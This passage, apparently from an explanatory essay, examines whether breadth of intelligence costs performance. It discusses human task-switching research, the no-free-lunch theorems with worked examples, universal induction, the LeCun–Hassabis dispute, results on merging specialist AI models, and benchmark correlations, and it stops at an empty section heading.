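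Eye movements provide a more direct test. In an experiment that Mayr and Grätz review, researchers tracked whether people looked at objects that belonged to the other task. People switched tasks better on trials where they did not look at those objects, and so were presumably well focused. A trade-off would predict worse switching on those trials. Mayr and Grätz suggest that a clearer mental representation of each task makes it easier to find and harder to confuse with others. They call the evidence for a general trade-off "surprisingly brittle".

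Their review has weaknesses. Comparisons between people usually find that stability and flexibility are unrelated or rise together, but the general factor could hide a trade-off, as in the budget example. Few of the studies considered speed and accuracy together, so a person who simply chose to be more careful might look more stable or less flexible. The disagreement continued at a neuroscience conference in March 2026, where *Something's Gotta Give* (Mathews, Braem and colleagues, 2026) reported a trade-off when rewards changed how much effort people made, while *Independent Regulation of Cognitive Stability and Flexibility in Visual Search* (Huang and Egner, 2026) reported that people regulated the two independently.

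The most plausible reading is that people can be both focused and flexible, but that this takes extra effort. If so, more resources can ease this trade-off too. Hoel's principle that adapting a mind to one thing handicaps it at something else would then be too strong even for the human brain.

### Which human limits machines lack

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist and computer scientist Thomas Griffiths traces many of the human mind's strengths to people's short lives, the fixed capacity of a single brain, and the lack of any way to copy knowledge directly from one brain to another.

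People have to learn from little data because a lifetime provides well under a million hours of experience. To survive, they also had to recognise dangers such as tigers without seeing thousands of examples. People manage this with good inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some explanations of its data to others. AI developers can often collect more data instead. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from about 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech.

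Because a brain's capacity is fixed, people break hard problems into parts and reuse old solutions. The fastest human methods for solving a Rubik's cube take about 50 moves and work through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. Researchers have used computers to show that 20 moves are always enough, but the shortest solutions have little structure, and listing them would take an enormous table. The human method takes more moves but needs much less memory and calculation. A machine with enough memory and computing power can use the shorter solution.

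Brains can't exchange their contents, so people rely on language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals. These let a group solve problems that no member could solve in a lifetime. AI models depend less on these methods, because a copy starts with everything the original has learned. But teams of AI agents often communicate in ordinary text, as people do, so they can still lose information when they divide up a task.

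Human limits on time, computation and communication make each other worse. A person who is short of time cannot add computing power to their brain, and cannot easily use someone else's. Machines can escape all three limits, though doing so costs money, so they have less need for the compromises people make. They may also lack the strengths that came from those compromises, such as learning quickly from a few examples. Learning this way matters most where data are scarce and money cannot buy more, as in parts of particle physics and cosmology.

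Griffiths expects machines to need human-like solutions when they face human-like limits. His example is a space probe that has to make its own decisions far from Earth, with little power and a slow radio link. But most AI systems run in data centres, where developers can add data, chips or copies of the system whenever the improvement is worth the cost.

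## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Hoel took the name of his principle from the no-free-lunch theorems, and other critics of the idea of general intelligence cite them too. A machine can ease many human trade-offs by having more data, memory and energy than a brain, but these theorems apply to every learner, whatever its resources. The theorems are correct, but people dispute how much they imply about the problems that humans and machines actually face.

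### The theorem for learning

Suppose an unknown target function assigns an output to each input in a finite set. A learner sees the outputs for some of the inputs, the training set, and has to predict the rest. In the simplest case, the training set contains no errors, and each prediction is either right or wrong.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that any two learning algorithms, A and B, then have the same average error:

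E(error | *d*, A) = E(error | *d*, B)

Here *d* is the training set, and E is the average over all target functions that fit it. The theorem rests on two assumptions: the average is uniform, so every possible target function counts equally, however irregular, and the error covers only inputs outside the training set.

### A proof by counting

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a simple version of the theorem. Suppose there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs, and the learner has seen the correct outputs for *m* of the inputs. Each of the *n* − *m* unseen inputs could have any of the *k* outputs, so *k*^(*n*−*m*) target functions fit the data. Fixing the output of one unseen input leaves *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of them, whichever output we choose. Every prediction for that input is therefore correct for the same number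 of functions, so none is better than another.

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal as an example. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes 8 kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible target functions. Suppose a learner has tried three hot kinds, which were tasty, and two cold kinds, which were not. One hot kind and two cold kinds are left, so 2³ = 8 of the functions fit what the learner knows.

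One learner follows the pattern and predicts that the hot bowl will be tasty and the cold ones will not. A contrarian learner predicts the opposite for all three.

| Hot bowl | First cold bowl | Second cold bowl | Pattern-follower's correct guesses | Contrarian's correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasty | Tasty | Tasty | 1 | 2 |
| Tasty | Tasty | Not | 2 | 1 |
| Tasty | Not | Tasty | 2 | 1 |
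| Tasty | Not | Not | 3 | 0 |
| Not | Tasty | Tasty | 0 | 3 |
| Not | Tasty | Not | 1 | 2 |
| Not | Not | Tasty | 1 | 2 |
| Not | Not | Not | 2 | 1 |
| | | **Total** | **12 of 24** | **12 of 24** |

Any other set of guesses also scores 12, because each guess is right for four of the eight functions. The five tastings could have turned out in 32 ways, each leaving eight functions that split the same way, so the tie holds across all 256 functions.

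Both assumptions matter. If the five bowls already tasted also counted, a learner that remembered them would average 6.5 correct out of 8, while one that forgot them and guessed would average 4. Most of learning theory counts inputs the learner has seen. Now suppose the scoring rule changes, so that a learner can answer with any number between 0 and 1 and its penalty is the square of the distance from the truth. Always answering 0.5 then gives an average penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for always answering 0 or 1, so hedging is better on average.

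### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search. A search algorithm looks for a low-cost option in a finite set, such as the shortest of many delivery routes. At each step it picks an option it has not tried, using only the costs it has seen so far. For any two algorithms A and B,

Σ P(costs seen | *f*, *m*, A) = Σ P(costs seen | *f*, *m*, B)

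where *m* is the number of options tried and the sum runs over every possible way *f* of assigning costs to options. Any measure of success that depends only on the costs seen therefore has the same average for both.

For example, if three options each have a score of 0 or 1, and lower is better, there are 8 possible ways to assign the scores. An algorithm that tries any two options will find a 0 in 6 of those 8 cases. Averaged over all possible assignments, an algorithm that always moves towards higher scores does as well as one that always moves towards lower scores.

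The theorem compares methods without counting running time or repeated tries of the same option. It also doesn't cover methods such as branch and bound, which discard whole groups of options by evaluating partial solutions.

Later work established exactly which sets of problems produce the tie. According to abstracts collected on the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, when every problem in a set is equally likely, all search algorithms tie on that set only if it is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the costs among the options always produces another problem in the set. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint showed that such sets are a negligible share of all possible sets. With 8 options and two possible costs, only 511 sets of problems qualify, out of about 10⁷⁷.

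Igel and Toussaint also argued that practical problems are unlikely to form such a set. For example, two delivery routes that differ only in the order of two neighbouring stops usually have similar lengths. Shuffling the lengths among the routes would destroy that similarity, and the lengths would no longer fit any real map.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

The learning theorem shows that data alone never tell a learner what to expect next. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps around from 18 to 0. Someone observes that an unknown function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But the formula

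*x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11)

fits the three observations equally well and turns 0 into 9. Preferring the simpler function is an inductive bias, and a learner without any such preference would do no better than chance.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of simple explanations doesn't get around the theorems, because working out which biases succeed is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. They imagine evolution starting with every possible creature in equal numbers. Each creature computes some function of the numbers from 0 to 18, and those that give a wrong answer die. After three days, the survivors have all answered three questions correctly, but only 1 in 19 of them survives a new question on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Real evolution could produce good learners because chemistry made some simple functions more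 common than others at the start.

Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, tests each method on data held back from training and keeps the one that does best. Under the uniform average, it has no advantage over anti-cross-validation, which keeps the one that does worst. Wolpert showed that each beats the other on "as many" target functions, when each win is weighted by its size. Any sensible scientist would still choose cross-validation, but the justification has to come from an assumption about the world.

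### How Wolpert reads the theorems

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that nobody should take them as advocating a uniform distribution over problems. He uses the uniform distribution as a tool for working out what happens under other distributions. In general, an algorithm's expected score is

expected score = Σ P(*f*) × (score on *f*)

where P(*f*) is the probability that *f* is the actual problem. Wolpert describes a good algorithm as one that is "aligned" with these probabilities.

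In the oatmeal example, suppose there is a 65% chance that all hot bowls are tasty and all cold ones are not, and a 5% chance of each of the other seven functions. The pattern-follower then expects

0.65 × 3 + 0.05 × 9 = 2.4 correct guesses out of 3

and the contrarian expects only 0.6.

Real problems aren't uniformly distributed, but Wolpert points out that this alone doesn't make any algorithm better than another. All algorithms still perform equally well when we average over all possible distributions. The theorems therefore imply that structure in the world helps only a learner whose assumptions match it, but they don't determine how well a learner can do.

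### What a better learner has to give up

Under the uniform average, a learner that beats chance on some target functions must do worse than chance on others. But those others need not be problems that anyone wants to solve, and the loss on each can be tiny. If a learner is perfect on one target function in a million, its average on the rest has to be

(0.5 − 0.000001) / (1 − 0.000001) ≈ 49.99995%

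instead of 50%. Almost all of those other functions have no pattern at all, so no learner could do well on many of them. A system could improve at medicine, engineering and music all at once and pay for it entirely on meaningless problems.

Wolpert and Macready point out that one search algorithm might beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose to it only slightly on many more. The two algorithms would perform equally well on average, but someone who faced only those few problems would strongly prefer the first.

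The theorem applies to humans and lizards as well as machines. On average over all possible target functions, a person predicts unseen cases no better than a lizard or a coin flip. Yet humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment below Hoel's essay on The Intrinsic Perspective. If the theorem is compatible with that gap, it is also compatible with an equally large gap between AI and humans. It therefore gives no reason to expect a limit near human ability, though it doesn't show that such a gap is possible.

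### Hoel's superorganism

Hoel supports his broader principle mainly with an analogy to living things. He asks readers to imagine a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than any organism already living there. It would have to survive more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Such a creature could not exist, and Hoel thinks the same is true of a mind that plays perfect Go, factors huge numbers quickly, bluffs at poker and tells funny stories.

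The superorganism has to beat every specialist in that specialist's own environment, which is a much higher standard than exceeding any individual human. Superintelligence also does not require performing every function perfectly, which Hoel doubts one integrated system could do.

Different abilities can also require incompatible bodies. Bacteria multiply quickly partly because they are tiny, and orcas can kill large prey partly because they are big, but no body can be both sizes. A computer can store both a Go program and a factoring program and run whichever is needed, though this takes more memory. People have used tools in a similar way, visiting deep-sea vents in submersibles and hunting whales from ships without evolving a body for either.

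Hoel suggests that his principle applies more strongly when environments are more varied and change more often. This partly fits the mathematics, since all learners perform equally well on average when every possible problem is equally likely, although this is also true of some uneven distributions. But environments on Earth don't come close to covering all possible problems evenly. They share the same physics and chemistry, and skills such as counting, remembering places and predicting what others will do are useful in many of them. Biologists might still find that most mutations involve trade-offs, but that would be evidence about organisms already adapted to their surroundings and would not follow from the theorems.

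### Finite energy and infinitely many tasks

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) base a version of the argument on limited resources in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy *E* equally among *N* tasks, each task gets *E*/*N*, which approaches zero as *N* grows without limit. A system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will therefore do better at them.

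The energy argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, though they present it as another way to frame the theorem. The theorem holds even for a learner with unlimited energy. Unlike the theorem, the energy argument assumes that each task requires its own share of energy, but tasks often share skills. Suppose it takes 100 units of energy to learn to read and 1 more unit to learn each subject from books. Someone with 200 units can then learn 100 subjects. If each subject required learning to read from scratch, 200 units would cover only one.

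A finite system would still run out of energy if it had to master infinitely many unrelated tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues use this point to object to defining general intelligence as competence at anything computable, and the objection is fair. But people can do only a finite number of tasks, and a machine with a thousand times as much energy as a person could give each of those tasks a thousand times as much.

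Goldfeder and colleagues propose the goal of building an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't, so they don't believe that AI must stay near the human level. They also argue that humans only seem general because we judge generality by our own abilities. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, yet it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. If they are right, humans are far from the best achievable performance in at least some areas, which counts against step 2 of the trade-off argument.

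Their case for specialisation is narrower than the slogan that an AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. They accept that one system might match a protein specialist if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Finding out whether current AI models lose performance by being broad requires experiments on those models.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the paper's four authors, had made a similar case in a public dispute in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025) reports that LeCun told a podcast there was "no such thing as general intelligence". He called the apparent generality of human minds an illusion and said that people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to explore enough possible moves.

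Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general architecture could, in principle, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as approximate versions of the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

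Goldfeder and colleagues answered that they had not confused the two ideas, because humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They wrote that people feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots".

They are right about the size of that space. A function of 60 yes-or-no features has 2⁶⁰ possible inputs, and writing out a typical function of this kind takes about 144 petabytes, far more than anyone could remember. But a typical function has no pattern to find, so failing to learn it is not really a blind spot in the ordinary sense. Hassabis's point about what a brain could learn in principle is also of limited use, because nobody has unlimited time and memory.

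Much of the disagreement goes away once the two sides specify which problems they mean. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that generality is meaningless without specifying the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system has. LeCun means all possible tasks, while Hassabis means what a system could learn with enough resources. Neither position rules out AI being much better than humans, as it already is at chess, LeCun's own example.

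### Real data have patterns

If real problems were like typical target functions, nobody could learn anything from them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether they are. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Random data almost never have a short program. The chance that a random string of bits has a program at least *k* bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−*k*), so fewer than one in 10²⁹ random strings has a program 100 bits shorter.

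Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets. Even counting the network itself, the code to run it and the information needed to correct its mistakes, the compressed version was much smaller than a plain list of labels for most of the tabular datasets they tried and for two standard image datasets. Labels drawn uniformly at random could almost never be compressed this much, so the real labels cannot plausibly have come from a uniform distribution.

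They also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, even in kinds of data they were not designed for. They rearranged tables about advertising clicks and flight delays into the shape of images and used them to train networks built for photographs. The networks learned the tables, and the simplicity of what they learned could explain most of their accuracy on new cases. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences generated by simpler formulas. This bias was stronger in larger versions of the model, and even language models with random, untrained parameters had it to some degree.

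A general system can also choose between specialised methods by testing them. With 95% confidence, a standard bound limits how far the true error of the chosen method can exceed its error on *n* test examples:

√((ln *N* + ln 20) / 2*n*)

where *N* is the number of methods it chose from. With 10,000 test examples, the limit is 2.2 percentage points for a thousand methods and 2.9 for a million. The system does need enough computing power to train and test them all, and at least one of them has to suit the task. But being open to many kinds of problem need not make it much less accurate on any one of them.

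Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute these findings but argue that they cannot explain why assuming simplicity should keep working. The evidence that real data are simple comes from data people have already seen, so relying on it assumes that the future will resemble the past. This is an old problem in philosophy, usually associated with David Hume, and it affects human reasoning as much as AI, so it can't explain why one should fall behind the other.

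### Justifying a method relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the uniform average already assumes that learning is impossible, because it treats the outputs a learner has seen as carrying no information about the rest. However the first five bowls of oatmeal tasted, the chance that the sixth is tasty is still one half. They see no reason to make that assumption, or to conclude that all learning algorithms are equally good.

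They also question the picture of a learner as a fixed procedure that turns data into predictions. Many standard methods take both data and a model, which is the set of prediction rules that the user considers plausible. One such method picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Given enough data, it will do nearly as well on new cases as the best rule in the model, whereas a method that picked the rule with the most errors would not. This justifies the method relative to the model, without assuming that the model suits the world.

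Wolpert accepts that such guarantees are mathematically correct but thinks people overinterpret them. They typically fix a target and average over the data that target might have produced, whereas a real learner has the data but not the target. They also usually measure error on all inputs, including those in the training set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with Wolpert that no learner that relies on data alone can succeed everywhere.

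If they are right, a bias that helps a mind with one task need not hurt it on another, because the mind can use a different model for each. A scientist does this when she assumes a straight-line relationship in one experiment and a repeating cycle in the next. Software can also switch models, and can test far more of them than a person could.

### Universal induction and the Legg–Hutter measure

A more ambitious reply is to include every computable pattern in one learner and give simpler ones more weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this method, called universal induction, in 1964. Roughly, the learner runs every possible prediction program and averages their predictions, giving a program of *L* bits a weight of 2^(−*L*).

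The weights limit how much worse the average can do than any one program in it. If a program gives the data a probability of *p*, the average gives them at least 2^(−*L*) × *p*. Measuring error by the logarithm of the probability,

error of the average − error of the program ≤ *L* bits

This limit applies to the whole sequence, whatever its length. If the best program for a task is 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) long, the universal learner's total loss exceeds that program's by at most 8,000 bits. Over a million predictions, that averages at most 0.008 bits each. The universal learner still does worse than the specialised program, but the average difference per prediction shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate.

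Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same weighting to define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure for an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Because the weights favour simple environments, agents do not all tie, and AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, gets the highest possible score. Hoel remarks that any human would score low on this measure, since most possible problems are ones that people are bad at, such as spotting two matching pixels on a screen. If he is right, the measure leaves a great deal of room above humans.

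The choice of weights is the weak point. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and an odd enough language can give almost any pattern a short program.

Ebtekar and colleagues try to solve the language problem by measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has, including any programming languages it can use. They prove that another predictor can beat universal induction by no more than the extra information its code contains about the data, plus a small constant. A weather program that contains local records might do better than a universal learner that lacks them, but it would lose most of this advantage once the learner could read the same records. On this account, specialists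 win because of what they know, and a generalist can acquire that knowledge without giving up what it knows about other subjects.

The proof assumes unlimited time and memory, because no computer can run universal induction exactly. Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that modern AI roughly approximates it, but they do not analyse how much computation a good approximation would need. A real system has limited parameters to store its knowledge and limited time to answer, so breadth could still make it worse at some tasks, even though the theorems do not imply that it must.

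## Whether breadth costs AI models performance

In an essay now on The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel wrote that specialists were already outcompeting generalists: "It's the generalists who are being replaced." Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialists to win. Many AI developers now test this routinely when they train separate specialist models and then try to combine them into one.

### How learning one task can harm another

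A neural network normally uses the same parameters for many tasks. Training changes the parameters in small steps. The gradient, which measures how the error varies with each parameter, determines the direction of each step. Two tasks interfere when raising a parameter reduces the error on one task but increases it on the other.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, *w*. Task A needs *w* = 1, task B needs *w* = 3, and the error on each task is the squared distance from the value it needs. Training on both tasks at once minimises

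(*w* − 1)² + (*w* − 3)²

The best compromise is *w* = 2, with an error of 1 on each task. At that point, training on task A lowers *w* as much as training on task B raises it, so more training doesn't help. If a developer instead trains the model on A and then only on B, the model undergoes what researchers call catastrophic forgetting, as *w* moves from 1 to 3 and the error on A rises from 0 to 4.

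Adding a second parameter, *v*, solves the problem. If the model uses *w* for task A and *w* + *v* for task B, then *w* = 1 and *v* = 2 give no error on either task. This kind of interference therefore comes from having too few parameters or failing to tell the tasks apart. It also depends on how different the tasks are. If B needed *w* = 1.1, a model that had learned A would already be nearly right on B, which is called transfer.

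### Forgetting and transfer in the same models

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, report scores that show both effects. They made five specialists from an open model with 30 billion parameters that handles text and images, and trained three of them only on their own subject. The table compares those three with the original model, a generalist of the same size, and the best specialist in each subject. All scores are out of 100.

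| Model | Science and maths | Questions about images | Documents and charts | Computer screens | Physical scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 58.2 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 51.0 | 58.1 |
| Science specialist | 72.9 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 15.9 | 51.5 | 56.0 |
| Image-question specialist | 63.1 | 66.4 | 56.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Physical-scene specialist | 50.6 | 58.4 | 72.1 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 59.4 |
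| Generalist | 71.0 | 64.9 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 57.1 | 69.8 |
| Best specialist in each subject | 72.9 | 66.4 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 56.0 | 70.9 |

Training on science and maths cut the model's score at finding items on a computer screen from 51.3 to 15.9. The other two specialist models also each became much worse at one subject, which fits Hoel's view that adapting a network to one thing makes it worse at another.

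But of the three specialists' twelve scores outside their own subjects, only three fell. Six rose by 1.4 to 9.1 points, and the other three barely changed. The image-question and physical-scene specialists even gained more on computer screens, which they had not trained on, than in their own subjects.

The generalist beats the original model in all five subjects, so the specialists' gains did not require their losses. The original model was far from the point where improving in one subject means getting worse in another.

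### What a generalist of the same size loses

Chang and colleagues built the generalist in two stages. They first took the changes that specialist training had made to the parameters, randomly dropped some, scaled up the rest, and averaged the results. The merged model scored 67.6 with no further training. They then used on-policy distillation, in which the merged model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities the relevant specialist would give each next token. Fifty rounds raised the average to 69.8, only 1.1 points below the best specialists.

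The generalist therefore kept about 91% of the specialists' improvement over the original model. It was 1.4 to 1.9 points behind in four subjects and 1.1 points ahead in the fifth. But the comparison is not purely between broad and narrow training, because the best specialists for documents and screens started from models trained on several subjects, and the generalist benefited from five specialists' training.

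Performance also depends on how a developer combines subjects in training. *RM-OPD* (2026) compares two ways to train models that grade other models' answers. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects lowered accuracy on a test of ordinary chat from 59.4% to 58.1%, while training specialists and then distilling them raised it to 61.0%. But the mixture scored higher on one creative-writing test, with 67.7% against 65.0%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model whose developers replaced mixed reinforcement learning entirely with specialist training and distillation.

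The effect of limited capacity is clearest in small models. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters recovered 95–98% of the gains of specialists its own size. When the teachers were 8-billion-parameter specialists, however, neither of two training methods let the small model learn nearly everything they taught on one set of tasks and also keep most of what it already knew. Ordinary training on the teachers' answers recovered 99% of the gains but lowered its scores on other subjects by 14.8 points. On-policy distillation lowered those scores by only 3.3 points but recovered just 73% of the gains.

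*MOPD* (2026) reports on MiMo-V2-Flash, a large model with 309 billion parameters that learned from specialist models in areas such as maths, programming and tool use. It matched or beat the relevant specialist on most benchmarks, though for some benchmarks in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the best available teacher was the general model itself. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), however, calls a slight loss from merging specialists inevitable and attributes it to limited capacity and interference between subjects.

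These results fit the idea that breadth reduces performance less in larger models, but they don't prove it, because the experiments used different subjects, tests and training methods. A controlled test would merge equally well-trained specialists at several model sizes and keep everything else the same.

### Where specialists still win

*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports that specialist training in a subject such as chemistry let an 8-billion-parameter model match a model with four times as many parameters. Specialising could therefore save a lot of computation for a company that needs only chemistry. A company that wants one model for everything could make it four times larger instead, though a specialist of that size might be better still.

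Developers have mostly chosen large general models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that early large language models, trained to predict fairly unselected web text, overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. It describes the field in late 2025 as dominated by models built to do everything, with exceptions such as Tab, which completes code as a programmer types in the coding tool Cursor. Hoel was right that AI would replace some generalists if he meant human ones, but general AI models have replaced specialised models more often than the reverse.

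Goldfeder and colleagues' main example on the other side is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Its developers designed and trained it for that one task, and it set a new standard of accuracy. The task suits a specialized model because it has its own kind of data and a clear measure of success, and being able to hold a conversation adds little.

General models have improved so quickly that a specialist's lead of a point or two is short-lived. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as one model for filling in forms, researching online, analysing scientific data and testing software. On a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. A specialist advantage of 1 or 2 points looks small beside this gain of about 7 points in one generation, although Chang and colleagues used different tests, so the points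 aren't strictly comparable.

### Experts inside the model and tools outside it

A mixture-of-experts model has some specialisation within a single network. Many of its layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, in place of one large one. For each token, a small component called a router selects a few experts to use. The model that Chang and colleagues started from stores 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, so it can hold far more knowledge than a 3-billion-parameter model for a similar amount of arithmetic. In the example with *w* and *v*, the router would ideally use *v* for task B but not for task A.

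Goldfeder and colleagues see such models as an admission that sharing all parameters doesn't work well. That is reasonable, but each model is still one system that does many jobs, which weakens their case against general AI. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 11 billion parameters per token and learned from specialist models in seven areas, including maths, programming and long documents. Its developers report that it stayed competitive with those specialists.

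Routing alone doesn't prevent forgetting, because further training can still change the experts and the parts of the network that all tasks share. The science specialist that lost most of its skill with computer screens was a mixture-of-experts model.

A general model can also call a separate specialist, such as AlphaFold or a copy of itself tuned for one job. This removes the competition for parameters, but someone has to store all the specialists, and the system has to choose the right one and interpret its output. In the table above, a system that always chose the best of the five specialists would average 70.9, compared with the generalist's 69.8. Storing five models instead of one would therefore gain roughly 1.1 points.

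It would also have to choose very reliably. On computer screens, the best specialist scores 79.7, the generalist 78.3 and the science specialist 15.9. If the system sent a fraction *p* of screen tasks to the science specialist by mistake, its average score would be

79.7 − 63.8 × *p*

The generalist would do better once *p* exceeded about 2%. Choosing is even harder when a task needs several skills at once, such as reading a chart on a screen to solve a physics problem.

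Calling specialists therefore moves much of the trade-off from the model's parameters to storage and coordination. Storage is cheap for a data centre, and human experts also have to coordinate, usually more slowly. How far AI can exceed people depends on how well the whole system works, so it makes little difference whether the specialised parts are inside the general model or outside it.

### Doing several tasks at once

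Sharing parameters creates a different problem when a network has to do two tasks in the same pass. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem with a simulated drone flying over an ocean. The drone's network received a GPS position and a camera image. There were four tasks, because the network could use either input to locate an object in the image or to classify it, for example as a whale or a boat.

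Suppose the network has to locate the GPS position in the image and also name the object the camera sees. If all tasks that use the same input share the same internal units, doing these two tasks together also activates two others, which are naming the object expected at the GPS position and locating the object the camera sees. The location output and the naming output then each receive two competing answers. Using separate units for each task avoids most of this interference, but the network has to learn to process each input twice.

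Ravi and colleagues varied how many of a neural network's units the tasks shared. With more sharing, the network learned faster but made more mistakes when it did two tasks at once. When they trained it to do tasks together, it developed more separate representations and learned more slowly. Even a network with no overlap made some errors. According to *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020), the best balance between shared and separate representations depends on how much the tasks have in common and how much there is to gain from doing them at once.

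A larger network still faces this trade-off. Alon, Cohen and colleagues proved in *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (2016) that the more connections a network has per unit on average, the fewer tasks it is guaranteed to be able to do together without interference, whatever its layout. Petri, Musslick and colleagues found in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) that the largest set of tasks a network can do at once grows in proportion to the network's size. But the expected number it can do grows far more slowly when an unpredictable environment determines which tasks come up together. They checked their method for measuring a network's capacity on 480 small trained networks with between 4 and 30 tasks.

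Petri and colleagues think this explains why people can walk and talk at the same time but can't do two long sums in their heads at once. If so, it may partly explain why people follow only one train of thought, and that limit may have evolved as a trade-off for faster learning.

AI models can avoid the limit by handling each task in a separate copy. Ravi and colleagues object that copies need memory and computation in proportion to the number of tasks. This matters less for memory in a data centre, because a chip can load a model's parameters once and apply them to many requests together, while keeping each request's intermediate results separate. Each extra task then needs its own working memory and computation, but not another full set of parameters. A brain can't separate its tasks like this, because the synapses that store what it has learned also carry its signals. The trade-off therefore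 persists in a single pass through one network as the network grows, but it does little to limit a system that can run many passes.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is the opposite of what one might expect if breadth greatly reduced performance. Epoch AI compared model rankings across benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. A correlation of 0.68 means that a model's rank on one benchmark accounts for about 46% of the variation in ranks on another.

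Epoch AI also looked for a general factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum, called the first component, captured about half of the variance. Benchmarks in science, maths, programming and games all had positive weights, mostly of similar size. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce, and the rest looked like noise.

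The second component had positive weights for tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as using a computer, and negative weights for vision and very hard maths. The five models that scored lowest on it were all from OpenAI, and the five that scored highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why it was named "Claudiness".

Some of the general factor comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost every task, which raises the correlations. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores using similar models, which may have made the first component look stronger.

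A general factor doesn't rule out trade-offs either. Like people with larger mental budgets, newer models have more resources, in their case more computation and better training, so all their scores can rise together even if each developer has to choose what to improve. Krakauer (2026) adds in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a general factor describes how abilities correlate, not simply how many there are. Models could show a strong general factor on existing benchmarks and still lack skills that those benchmarks don't test.

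Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the general factor. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. The "contingent" explanation is that each ability needs separate data and work, but scores rise together because developers pay to improve the many abilities customers want. Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths.

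If the contingent explanation is right, adding parameters would make room for more abilities, but developers would still have to pay to train each one, so the total cost would grow with the number of abilities, however large the model. This would slow progress in areas where data are scarce or few customers will pay, but it would not set an upper limit. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many tasks developers can include in training.

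### Uneven abilities in the best models

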